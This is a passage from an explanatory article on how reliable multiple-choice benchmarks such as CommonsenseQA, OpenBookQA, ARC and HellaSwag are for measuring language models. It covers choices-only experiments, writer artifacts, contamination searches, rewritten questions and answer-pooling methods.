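where p_i is the share of people who choose option i and q_i is the probability that the model gives it. A perfect match scores zero. Suppose that 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. With an ordinary key, a model that gives A a probability of 99% gets full marks. Its divergence is 1.18 (using natural logarithms), because it almost rules out an answer that two in five people prefer. A model that gives each option 50% has a divergence of only 0.02.

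With this method, models would no longer lose points for choosing a defensible answer or gain them by learning which of two good answers the test's authors preferred. It would also preserve minority views, which a majority vote discards. Ying and colleagues think it matters most for subjects such as humour and morality, which have no independent standard of correctness.

But it would take many more human answers. Estimating a 60% share to within 10 points requires about 92 people per question, or 105,000 answers for CommonsenseQA's 1,140 test questions. Palta and colleagues paid $1,052 for 6,530 judgments, or about 16 cents each, so 105,000 would cost roughly $17,000. A large company could afford that, but it is a lot for a university group, and surveying several countries would multiply the cost.

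A badly worded question can also produce a spread of answers. Ying and colleagues distinguish this from real disagreement, but the answers alone may look the same in both cases. On the film question, a model could score very well by reproducing people's confusion.

The method also rewards models for reproducing human disagreement, which is different from being right. When Nguyen and colleagues treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would agree, GPT-3.5's statement scores had a correlation of 0.33 with people's, and the newer GPT-4o's had a correlation of only 0.13. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, probably because of the training that turns them into assistants. But a person who is sure of an answer isn't showing a lack of common sense, even if 40% of other people disagree. Ying and colleagues therefore separate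 human-level AI, which is as accurate as people, from human-like AI, which also shares their doubts, disagreements and mistakes. Scoring against the spread of answers measures how human-like a model is, while the human baselines of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA were meant for judging whether its accuracy is human-level.

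## Experiments that hide the question from the model

Chizhov and colleagues found that models often pick the right HellaSwag ending even when the beginning is missing. Other researchers have run this kind of choices-only test on science and commonsense questions. For the OpenBookQA question about heat, a model would see only a pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy and a cotton hat, with no hint that the question was about heat. If the options held no clue to the answer, a model would score about 25% on a large set of four-option questions. A model that reliably does better is using something in the options.

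Sometimes a model uses only the order of the answer options. When workers first wrote the OpenBookQA questions, option A was correct in 69% of them, so a program that always chose A would have looked very capable. Mihaylov and colleagues shuffled the options to prevent this. Other sets have milder imbalances, so researchers often compare choices-only scores with the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter most often correct.

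### OpenBookQA's own choices-only solvers

Mihaylov and colleagues ran choices-only tests and published the results with the question set. They trained two small neural networks on the answer options from the 4,957 training questions, without the question text. Each network processes an option's words forwards and backwards and condenses them into a vector (a list of numbers).

The plausible-answer detector considers one option at a time. It gives option i the score

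s_i = w · r_i,

where r_i is the option's vector and w is a list of weights learned in training. It then chooses the option with the highest score. A network like this can learn that "a magical place" or "flying cats" is rarely the right answer to a science question. It scored 49.6% on the test questions.

The odd-one-out solver compares the options with one another. For each pair, it calculates a number a(i, j) for how closely the two are related, again with weights learned in training. It adds up these numbers for each option,

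t_i = Σ a(i, j), summed over the other three options j,

and chooses the option with the lowest total. The idea is that writers usually start with the right answer and then invent three wrong ones, which tend to resemble each other. This solver scored 50.2%. Both scores varied by about a point between training runs, so neither solver is clearly better.

A third network received the questions as well as the answer options and chose the option that best matched each question. It also scored 50.2%. The best score on OpenBookQA at publication was about 50%, which a program could reach without the questions, so that score is poor evidence that the first models had learned any science.

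The networks also tended to succeed on the same questions. All of them, including those that saw the question text, were right on 34.4% of the development questions. If their successes were independent, even three networks that were each right 55% of the time would all be right on only 17%. The networks tested were probably picking up many of the same cues.

The question text helped a great deal once a network had the relevant knowledge. When Mihaylov and colleagues gave a similar network the question, the science fact behind it and the question writer's note of the second fact needed, its accuracy rose to 76.9%.

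### Question writers' habits

Some of the cues that trained networks pick up may come from the habits of individual question writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using BERT on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and a set of sentence pairs.

They first told BERT who had written each question by adding an identifier to the text. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, although the second gain could easily be due to chance. They then trained BERT to recognize each set's five most productive writers without the identifier. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications and is 1 for a perfect result, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top writers and was 0.80 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. A model can therefore often tell from the text alone who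 wrote a question.

In another experiment, Geva and colleagues formed five groups of five less productive writers each and trained BERT without one group's questions at a time. They compared BERT's accuracy on the excluded questions with its accuracy on an equal number of random ones.

On OpenBookQA, BERT did worse on all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. The largest drop was in a group of only about 44 questions, so it amounts to ten extra mistakes, but large drops in all five groups are hard to attribute to luck. On CommonsenseQA, BERT did worse on two groups, by 6 and 10 points, and better on the other three, by 2 to 7 points. These differences varied so much between runs that they are inconclusive.

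Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers' questions are simply harder. They held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that writer's questions into the training set, removing other questions to keep the set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be unlikely if the questions were inherently hard.

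Part of the gain might come from a writer's favourite subjects rather than from phrasing. Either way, BERT was learning something specific to the writer. Even a small benefit of this kind could explain KEAR's half-point lead over the human baseline on CommonsenseQA.

### Large models with a few examples

Prompted models usually get only a handful of examples, so they have much less chance to learn the patterns in a test. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 without showing them the questions. Each model saw 5 to 25 examples, each with four options and the correct letter, and then had to choose among options from ARC, MMLU or HellaSwag.

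Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline. These models are weak by current standards, but the study also tested several explanations for their success.

One explanation is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Balepur and colleagues designed three prompts that a model could answer only if it remembered the correct letter. All three included the question, but the first put the text of the right answer next to all four letters, the second listed the four letters with nothing next to them, and the third gave no options. Across all models and test sets, accuracy exceeded the majority baseline only once, and then only slightly.

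This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorized the letters, but weaker evidence against memorization in general. A model could have memorized that the answer to a question about minerals was "luster" without memorizing that luster was option C. That wouldn't help with these prompts, but it could help the model choose luster from a list of four options.

The next experiment tested whether models favour certain options, such as ones that contain "always". The model saw one option at a time, without the question, and judged whether it was correct. If it accepted k of the four options, it scored 1/k when the right one was among them and zero otherwise. If it rejected all four, it scored 0.25, the same as a guess. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options at once, so comparing the options must have helped them.

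On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when given one ending at a time than when given all the endings together. HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written, and a model may be able to detect this from a single ending.

Balepur and colleagues also trained a smaller model, T5-Large, on the options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but close to the majority baseline on ARC. They conclude that large models succeed on ARC by using knowledge from their earlier training rather than statistical patterns in the options. That is plausible, but ARC is also much smaller than HellaSwag, so T5 had far less data to learn from.

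A model might also infer the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fit the options and then, in a separate step, to answer it. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored about as well this way as when they chose an option directly. To check whether the models were using the questions they wrote, the researchers replaced those questions with unrelated ones, and accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases.

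The two methods succeeded on partly the same questions. Their agreement averaged 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So guessing the question is probably only one of several methods models use.

The researchers then examined 50 ARC questions that LLaMA-2 had answered correctly in this way. In 43 cases, at least one of the options answered the question LLaMA-2 had written, and 18 of those 43 questions tested the same knowledge as the original. They found no such match among 50 wrong answers. None of the 18 repeated the original's wording, which makes word-for-word memorization unlikely. In a separate sample of 100 ARC questions, LLaMA-2's version matched the original 28 times.

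### Models that write out their reasoning

Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers some insight into how they choose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. The models were given no worked examples and were told to use any strategy necessary. All of them scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

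The table gives the ARC scores of six other models. In the last column, the models could also answer "I don't know".

| Model, without the question | No written reasoning | Written reasoning | Written reasoning, with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 46.6% |
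| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 45.0% |

When models saw only the answer choices, written reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, whereas it usually helped when they could also see the question. Longer reasoning made little further difference. The models may therefore be choosing in much the same way whether or not they write out their reasoning.

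Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning in 180 responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B gave to ARC questions, and identified five strategies. A model might recall a fact that makes one option true by itself, such as that living things need energy to survive. It might eliminate false options, such as one in which spiders eat grass. It might notice a pattern, for example that three of the options are non-renewable resources, or try to infer the hidden question. It might also rely on a shallow cue, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

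One response from Gemini combines several of these. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. Gemini identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal, then chose trees on the grounds that a school exam question was more likely to be about renewable resources.

Shallow cues were less successful than the other strategies. On ARC, responses that used one had about half the odds of being right. On MMLU, no strategy made a clear difference.

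When a model tried to infer the question, its version matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. For MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that models can succeed by reconstructing the question and answering it, which requires the knowledge the question was meant to test.

The 83% covers only successful responses in which the model tried to infer the question, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 got 83% of its right answers this way. A model might also choose its answer before inferring the question. It might settle on trees for some other reason, then think of a question that trees would answer, such as one about renewable resources. Choosing the right option would then lead it to the matching question, so matches would be far more common among right answers than wrong ones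 even if inferring the question never helped.

The reasoning might also be unrelated to how a model really chose. Balepur and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Given only the reasoning, GPT-5 could tell which option the model had chosen in more than 90% of cases. The researchers also altered the options of 42 ARC questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched to a different answer.

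These checks show that the reasoning is consistent with the answers and responds to the options. But an invented justification could also pass them, as could a sensible argument for a memorized answer. Balepur and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the reasoning is faithful and treat it as "soft evidence".

Changing the feature that a model claims to use is a more direct test, and the researchers give one example. The hidden question was whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, saying it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle. This change of answer is much stronger evidence for Gemini's stated reason than its explanation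 alone, although it is a single case.

### What the gap between the two scores shows

Suppose that a model answers a share F of the questions correctly when it can see them, and a share C when it sees only the options. The questions it gets right both times can't make up more than C of the test. So the share that it gets right only when it can see the question is at least

F − C.

This share also can't exceed 1 − C, because it consists entirely of questions that the model got wrong from the options alone.

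GPT-5's accuracy on ARC with the question hidden, C, is 55.7%. GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC in 2023 with the question visible. If GPT-5's full accuracy, F, is the same, F − C is 40.6% and 1 − C is 44.3%, so in a sample of 1,000 questions it would answer between 406 and 443 correctly only when it could see them. It would need to use the questions to reach its full score, however it uses the options.

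It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5 solves the other 55.7% by shortcuts. For one thing, C includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 works out the answer from the options for a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, then

C = k + (1 − k)/4.

With C = 0.557, k is 0.41, and the other 15 points are luck. A model still needs the question to answer the items it got right by blind guessing. If GPT-5 also gets that 41% right when it sees the question, it would need the question to answer another 55% of the test correctly (96.3 − 40.9 = 55.4), well above the minimum of 40.6%. The 41% is only a rough estimate, because a model may be able to rule out an option or two, and so its guesses are often better than blind ones.

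Some of the successes also involve knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Choosing trees requires knowing that trees are renewable and coal isn't. This differs from choosing a number because it looks messy, but both count equally towards C.

A model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is available. On SuperGPQA, a few models without written reasoning scored almost as well with the options alone as with the full question. F − C is then close to zero, so it sets only a very low minimum for how often they needed the question. It doesn't show that they ignored the question when they had it.

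Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models ignore the question. They looked for pairs of questions that could share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different right answers. A model that ignores the question and always prefers the same option gets one question in each pair right, so it scores 50%, no better than chance.

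They found 820 suitable questions in six sets, including ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and gave them to 12 models. Any models that owed their high rank on the original questions to the options alone should have fallen well behind on the new ones, but the ranking hardly changed. Its correlation with the original ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.88 with five worked examples and 0.91 with ten, which means only about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

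The unchanged ranking is evidence that no model relied on the options much more than the others. It is weaker evidence about how much they all relied on them, because the ranking would also have stayed the same if every model had benefited equally. The models were weaker than GPT-5, which may be better at extracting information from options.

A later audit, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), counted shortcuts more selectively. It asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer from the options alone and to guess the missing question. It counted a shortcut only if the models chose the correct answer but guessed a question that didn't match the original. The audit then measured the average accuracy of ten models on the full questions.

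| Set | Questions with a shortcut | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 70% | 78% |
| OpenBookQA | 86% | 87% |
| ARC | 85% | 88% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 79% |

When models could see the question, they did slightly worse on questions that contained one of these shortcuts than on the others, which suggests that they did not rely heavily on the shortcuts. Removing the questions with shortcuts from all 12 sets in the audit also left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. The automatic judge that classified the questions agreed with people on 82% of a validation sample, but it would have to be much less accurate to hide a large advantage from shortcuts.

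### Flawed questions or real knowledge

Many researchers see high choices-only scores as a sign of flawed tests. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the answer options alone. With ten options per question, chance is 10%, but the classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 34% on SuperGPQA. It scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a set of questions about images, without being given the images or the questions.

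They suspect that the growing use of language models to write distractors makes the problem worse. They also regard such scores as minimum estimates of how much the options reveal about the answer, since a better classifier might find more cues. But they acknowledge that a language model doesn't necessarily use these cues when it can see the question.

A question can require real knowledge and still be answerable from its options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 questions from the exam for Ukraine's appellate judges. One asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor has "various" in place of "minor". Anyone who knows the civil code well can recognize the correct wording without seeing the question. A right answer is therefore evidence of legal knowledge,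 but not of understanding the question.

Ovcharov tried to fix the exam by removing questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. He showed it the options in eight random orders and dropped any question that it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, below the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.6, which he had not used for the filtering, scored 51.5%. Filtering with one model may therefore leave questions that a stronger model can still answer from the options alone.

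Ovcharov also checked how much of each model's score came from a preference for certain answer positions. He put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a model choosing by position alone would average exactly 25%. Llama 3.1 8B had scored 29.2% mainly because it chose option A on 92% of the questions. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points higher than it would have by following its position preferences alone.

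Whether models can succeed this way depends on the format of the options. Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a set of law exam questions with options such as "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the question. These options are meaningless without the question, and models scored at chance.

To try to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, *BenchMarker* counts a correct answer as a shortcut if the question the model infers from the options doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but the share with a shortcut was only 6%, because in most cases the models had worked out the question. On HellaSwag, the share was 31%. That may be an overestimate, because the beginning of a particular video caption is much harder to reconstruct than a typical exam question.

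The rule assumes that reconstructing the question is a legitimate skill. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, treat it as a possible sign of memorization. They showed models only the options from medical exam questions, and the strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. They accept that distinctive options can make a question guessable, but memorization is a more plausible explanation when a model reconstructs a detailed clinical case than when it reconstructs a question about which resource is renewable. When shown the full questions, the models remained accurate on those they had failed to reconstruct, so neither memorization nor guessing the question from its options explains most of their success.

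## Experiments that rewrite the questions or change the answer format

If a model can apply the fact that metals conduct heat, it should be able to do so however a question is phrased. Researchers test this by rewording questions that models already answer well, or by changing the answer format, and measuring how far scores fall. A score may fall because the model had memorized the original question and its answer, or because the rewrite removed a shortcut, such as a distractor that was easy to dismiss. Both are reasons to doubt the original score. The score may also fall because the new question is harder, has a wrong answer key, or has two good answers, and a fall for those reasons doesn't discredit the original score.

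| Possible cause of the fall | Control that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Memorized questions | New questions of the same kind, written after the model's training ended |
| A shortcut removed | A version with the same new format that still contains the shortcut |
| A harder question | People answer both versions |
| A faulty rewrite | People who didn't write the rewrites check the answer key |

Human scores on the rewritten questions are especially useful because they should fall if the new versions are harder or faulty. A model's score that stays the same after rewriting is harder to interpret, since a model trained on the original question may still reproduce its answer when only a few words have changed.

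### Searching training text for the questions

The most direct evidence of contamination is a copy of the question in a model's training data. Companies usually keep that data private, so researchers search public collections of web text instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of text and searched it for questions from 24 tests. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, with each string starting one word after the last. A question's contamination score is

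η = (strings that appear in the text) / (all strings in the question).

They call a question "dirty" if η is at least 80%. The table gives the share of dirty questions in samples of up to 1,000 test questions. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are text collections that end in 2020 and 2022, and the last two columns are for snapshots of the web from early 2025.

| Set | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 snapshot | Second 2025 snapshot |
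|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| ARC Easy | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 24 tests, 82.6% of the test questions found in the DCLM-baseline training data appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format. Some copies come from online quizzes and others from research papers that quote examples. For instance, a paper in the Pile includes an OpenBookQA question about what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, along with the answer, a gecko. A few matches are coincidences, such as the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appeared in a scrap of unrelated dialogue.

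The search may have missed copies of HellaSwag questions, despite the zeros. Most of the questions come from how-to articles on the web, and the search finds only exact copies, including capital letters, so small differences in formatting could hide a match. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a set of training data, reports a search that also counted near-exact matches. It covered 62 million documents, a much smaller collection, and found 82 questions from HellaSwag, 37 from ARC Easy, 34 from CommonsenseQA, 29 from ARC Challenge and one from OpenBookQA. The results for HellaSwag and OpenBookQA differ so much from those of Xu, Liu and colleagues that neither search reliably shows what a particular model was trained on.

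*FLUX* calls the contamination negligible because only 243 of the 62 million documents contained test questions. But a single document can contain a whole test, so the share of test questions found matters more than the share of documents. For example, the 34 CommonsenseQA questions came from nine documents.

Developers can remove the copies they find. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a procedure for ARC, HellaSwag and several other tests. The procedure finds sequences of 8 to 13 units that appear in both the training text and the test, then deletes each one from the training text along with up to 200 characters on either side. It keeps sequences that occur more than 10,000 times, because they are common phrases rather than test material. This limit is cautious, since manual checks suggested that common phrases begin at around 300 occurrences.

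Matching words can't catch a question that someone has paraphrased. *IronLLM* (2026) adds a search by meaning, which turns each training instruction and test question into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity of the two,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A value near 1 suggests that the two texts have similar meanings. The search counts them as a match only if they also ask for the same thing, because an independently written question about steel and heat isn't a leak of the OpenBookQA question.

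### How much memorization could explain

The highest scores on these tests put a limit on how much partial contamination could matter. Suppose that a share d of the questions leaked and that a model answers all of those from memory. If its overall accuracy is F, its accuracy on the remaining questions is

(F − d) / (1 − d).

GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge. If 32.6% of the questions had leaked, it would still have scored 94.5% on the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.2% on OpenBookQA, and at the highest contamination rate in the table it would have scored 96.0% on the questions that hadn't leaked. These are worst cases, because the models would presumably have got most of the leaked questions right anyway.

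The leaks found so far are too few to explain scores this high. If GPT-4's accuracy on unseen questions were only 80%, about 82% of the test would have to have leaked to produce its score. Leakage on that scale is still possible, because anyone can download the full test with its answers, and a search of ordinary web text wouldn't show whether a developer had trained on those files.

Newly written questions would be better evidence, but they need their own controls. A fine-tuned model can score lower just because different people wrote the questions, as Geva and colleagues found with BERT on OpenBookQA. The new set would also have to be large. If a model scored 90% on 1,000 old questions and 87% on 1,000 new ones, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of 2.8 points. Rewriting existing questions is cheaper and allows each question to be compared directly with its rewrite.

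### Seven ways to rewrite HellaSwag

In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote 1,600 questions in seven ways each, making 11,200 new questions. The originals came from HellaSwag and a Chinese counterpart built for the study. Alibaba's Qwen-Max model produced 24,260 rewrites, and human checkers discarded more than half.

In one original question, a lady walks up to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The correct ending is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head.

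| Kind of rewrite | What the barbell question becomes |
|---|---|
| Restatement | The same scene and right ending in different words |
| Reversal | She lifts the weight, and the model picks what came before |
| Cause | The model picks the reason why she lifts it |
| Ordering | The model puts the sentences in order |
| Changed scenario | She decides against lifting, so a different ending is right |
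| Negation | The model picks what she will not do |
| Missing answer | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones her workout, so "none of the above" is right |

People did slightly better on the rewrites than on the originals, but all 41 models did worse. For some models, the table averages the Chinese and English results.

| Respondent | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% |
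| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.1% | 45.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models lack a true understanding of the commonsense knowledge behind the questions, but the results for each kind of rewrite make this less clear. Restatement, the most direct test of whether a model has memorized the wording, had little effect on scores. This is evidence against memorized wording as the main source of high scores, although a model could still have recognized the wrong endings, which stayed the same.

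Negation was by far the hardest kind, with an average accuracy of 9%. Guessing would get 25%, so the models must have systematically chosen wrong options. For the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the main experiment used cloze scoring, which takes the continuation the model rates most probable as its answer. After "The lady will not", a model may assign a higher probability to an ending about lifting weights than to a bizarre one, even if it can correctly predict what she will do.

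The example that Li and colleagues publish for negation is also flawed. The answer marked correct, "swings and lands in her arms", is ungrammatical after "will not", while two of the wrong options fit grammatically. In their example of a changed scenario, the lady decides not to lift the barbell, but the answer marked correct is again "swings and lands in her arms". Another option, that she pulls the barbell forward, makes more sense. Negation and changed scenarios account for more than half of the fall in scores for almost all the models. If GPT-4o is one of those models, its average fall on the other five kinds of rewrite was less than 10 points.

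The human score of 96.9% suggests that faults like these are uncommon, but the human figures are inconsistent. Li and colleagues report that people got both the original and the rewrite right in 91.0% of pairs. If the same people had answered both versions of every question, that figure would be at least 92.9% (96.0 + 96.9 − 100). The scores therefore probably come from different people or different samples, which makes the human control weaker than it looks.

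The prompt also affected accuracy on the rewrites. The open-weight models' average rose from 44.8% to 65.5% when they saw three worked examples and reasoned in English before answering. Their original scores had therefore underestimated their knowledge.

### CommonsenseQA 2.0

A month after Microsoft announced that KEAR had passed the human baseline on CommonsenseQA, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) released *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, on which models again scored far below humans. They collected its yes/no questions through a game in which players tried to mislead a model. Players earned five points if the model answered wrongly and three if it answered correctly, plus four for each of two suggested phrases they used. Players lost points if other people rejected their question or disagreed with their answer.

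Players competed against RoBERTa, which the researchers retrained five times on the players' questions so that nobody could keep exploiting the same weakness. As RoBERTa improved, the questions became harder for other models too, and the accuracy of larger ones fell from 74% to 66%. The final set contains 14,343 of the 144,682 questions that players wrote.

Individual people were right 90.3% of the time, and a majority vote was right 94.1%. The best model, the 11-billion-parameter Unicorn, scored 70.2%, and GPT-3 scored 52.9%, barely better than chance. As with adversarial filtering, some of the gap between people and models came from rewarding questions that a model answered incorrectly.

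The researchers also wrote 276 variations on 60 of the questions. For example, they varied a question about whether a bird has three wings by asking whether it has any wings, or only one. Unicorn answered 68.8% of the questions correctly, but got every question right in only 18.3% of the 60 groups. Talmor and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is inconsistent.

The figure is low partly because a group counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. With an average of 5.6 questions per group and independent errors, a model that is right 68.8% of the time would get about 12% of groups entirely right (0.688^5.6 = 0.12), and a person who is right 90.3% of the time would get only 56%. But errors shouldn't be independent if the fact is known, since someone who knows how many wings a bird has should get all the questions about it right. Unicorn did only slightly better than independent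 errors would predict, which is evidence that it often lacked the underlying fact.

The 70.2% is now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model described in *General Decision Models* scored 91% on a sample of 200 questions from the original CommonsenseQA, and today's best models are stronger still. Recent scores on the second version are hard to find. Wizwand's *Question Answering on CSQA 2*, an online results table, lists three versions of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from March 2026, with scores between 49% and 60.4%. Researchers still use the questions to study other problems. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) included 1,000 of them in the data used to train programs that predict whether a model's answer is right. These results don't show how far the leading models of 2026 are from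 the human score.

### Moving or removing the right option

Other experiments keep the question and change the options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes CircularEval, which rotates the options through every position and gives a model credit only if it answers correctly each time. With four options, the chance of earning credit by guessing falls from 1/4 to 1/256. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 85% on the ordinary test and 80.1% with rotation, a drop of almost five points even if it had memorized nothing.

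Rotating the answer options detects models that favour a particular letter or have memorized which letter is correct, but not models that use clues in the options themselves. For example, a model that picks "trees" because the other options are non-renewable will pick it whatever the order of the options.

Eltahir and colleagues also mention a test by Salido, Gonzalo and Marco that replaces the right option with "none of the others". A model that has memorized the right answer can't find it in the list and has to reject each remaining option. But the change doesn't work for every question. If it replaced the steel spoon in the OpenBookQA question about heat, one of the remaining three options would still conduct heat best, so "none of the others" would be wrong.

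A model may also be reluctant to reject every option, whether or not it has memorized the answer. Eltahir and colleagues had models match questions about a passage to answers in a shared list, after removing some of the right answers. The instructions allowed the reply "none", but Qwen3-32B still gave an answer to 99% of the questions whose right answer was missing. When each question had its own options, including "none of these", the figure fell to 52%. Gemini 3.6 Flash's figure fell from 28% to 12%, but it wrongly rejected all the options on 27% of the answerable questions, up from 14%. A lower score on a "none of the others" test could therefore come from memorization or from reluctance to reject every option.

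### Answering without options

Removing the answer options eliminates any clues in them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues gave models only the question and had them write an answer. A second model then compared this answer with the correct one.

They first tested the method on mathematics problems, where software can check written answers reliably. They measured agreement with this check using Scott's π,

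π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement. Comparing written answers with the correct one gave a π of 0.97, even when the comparing model was small. Multiple-choice results for the same problems gave only 0.26. In most of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer unaided.

The length of the responses suggests one way that options help. Models tended to write more when they had options, because they often solved the problem first, found that their answer wasn't listed and so must be wrong, and tried again. This is useful in an exam, but people who ask a chatbot an ordinary question don't provide a list of possible answers.

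When models had to write their own answers to GPQA Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested scored 60%. Some chat models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up the ranking, while Llama 4 Scout fell sharply. A test that looks saturated in multiple-choice form may therefore still separate models when the options are removed. But the existing human scores for GPQA come from people who saw the options, so they are not a fair comparison for the models' written-answer scores.

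Many questions don't have a single correct answer once their options are removed. Chandak and colleagues kept only those with a single, sufficiently specific answer, which removed more than half of the questions and left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. The same filter would probably remove a larger share of the commonsense sets. A person who is asked where to stand to see water falling on a river without getting wet could reasonably say "the bank" or "a viewing platform" instead of "a bridge". The OpenBookQA question about heat can't be answered at all without knowing what "these" are.

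### Answer pooling

Answer pooling, which Eltahir and colleagues introduced in September 2026, makes a test harder without new questions or labels. It works on groups of questions about the same passage or topic. For QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take five questions about one passage, each with four options.
2. Combine the 20 options into a single shuffled list.
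3. Give the model the passage, the questions and the list.
4. Have it assign an option to each question without using any option twice.

With N questions and M options in the list, the probability of guessing the whole group correctly is

(M − N)! / M!.

When five questions share 20 options and each option can be used only once, the chance of guessing all five answers correctly is 1 in 1,860,480, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five ordinary four-option questions. For a single question, the chance falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20.

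The pooled list still contains every original option, so a model that recognizes the right answer should do as well as before, provided that no other option fits. A model that found the answer by ruling out three weak distractors now also has to rule out the other questions' options. Eltahir and colleagues use the term "elimination credit" for the accuracy lost through pooling. The last column of the table shows the results of a control.

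| Model on QuALITY | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit | Unrelated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 0.03 | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 0.12 | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 0.14 | 90.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.2% | 47.4% | 0.24 | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 0.24 | 76.1% |

The control tests whether models lose accuracy just because the list is long and the task is unfamiliar. The unrelated pool keeps the same questions, right answers, instructions and number of options, but replaces every wrong option with a right answer from another group. All 11 text models did at least as well with this pool as on the ordinary test. So the new format alone doesn't explain the losses, which appear only when the list contains plausible wrong options.

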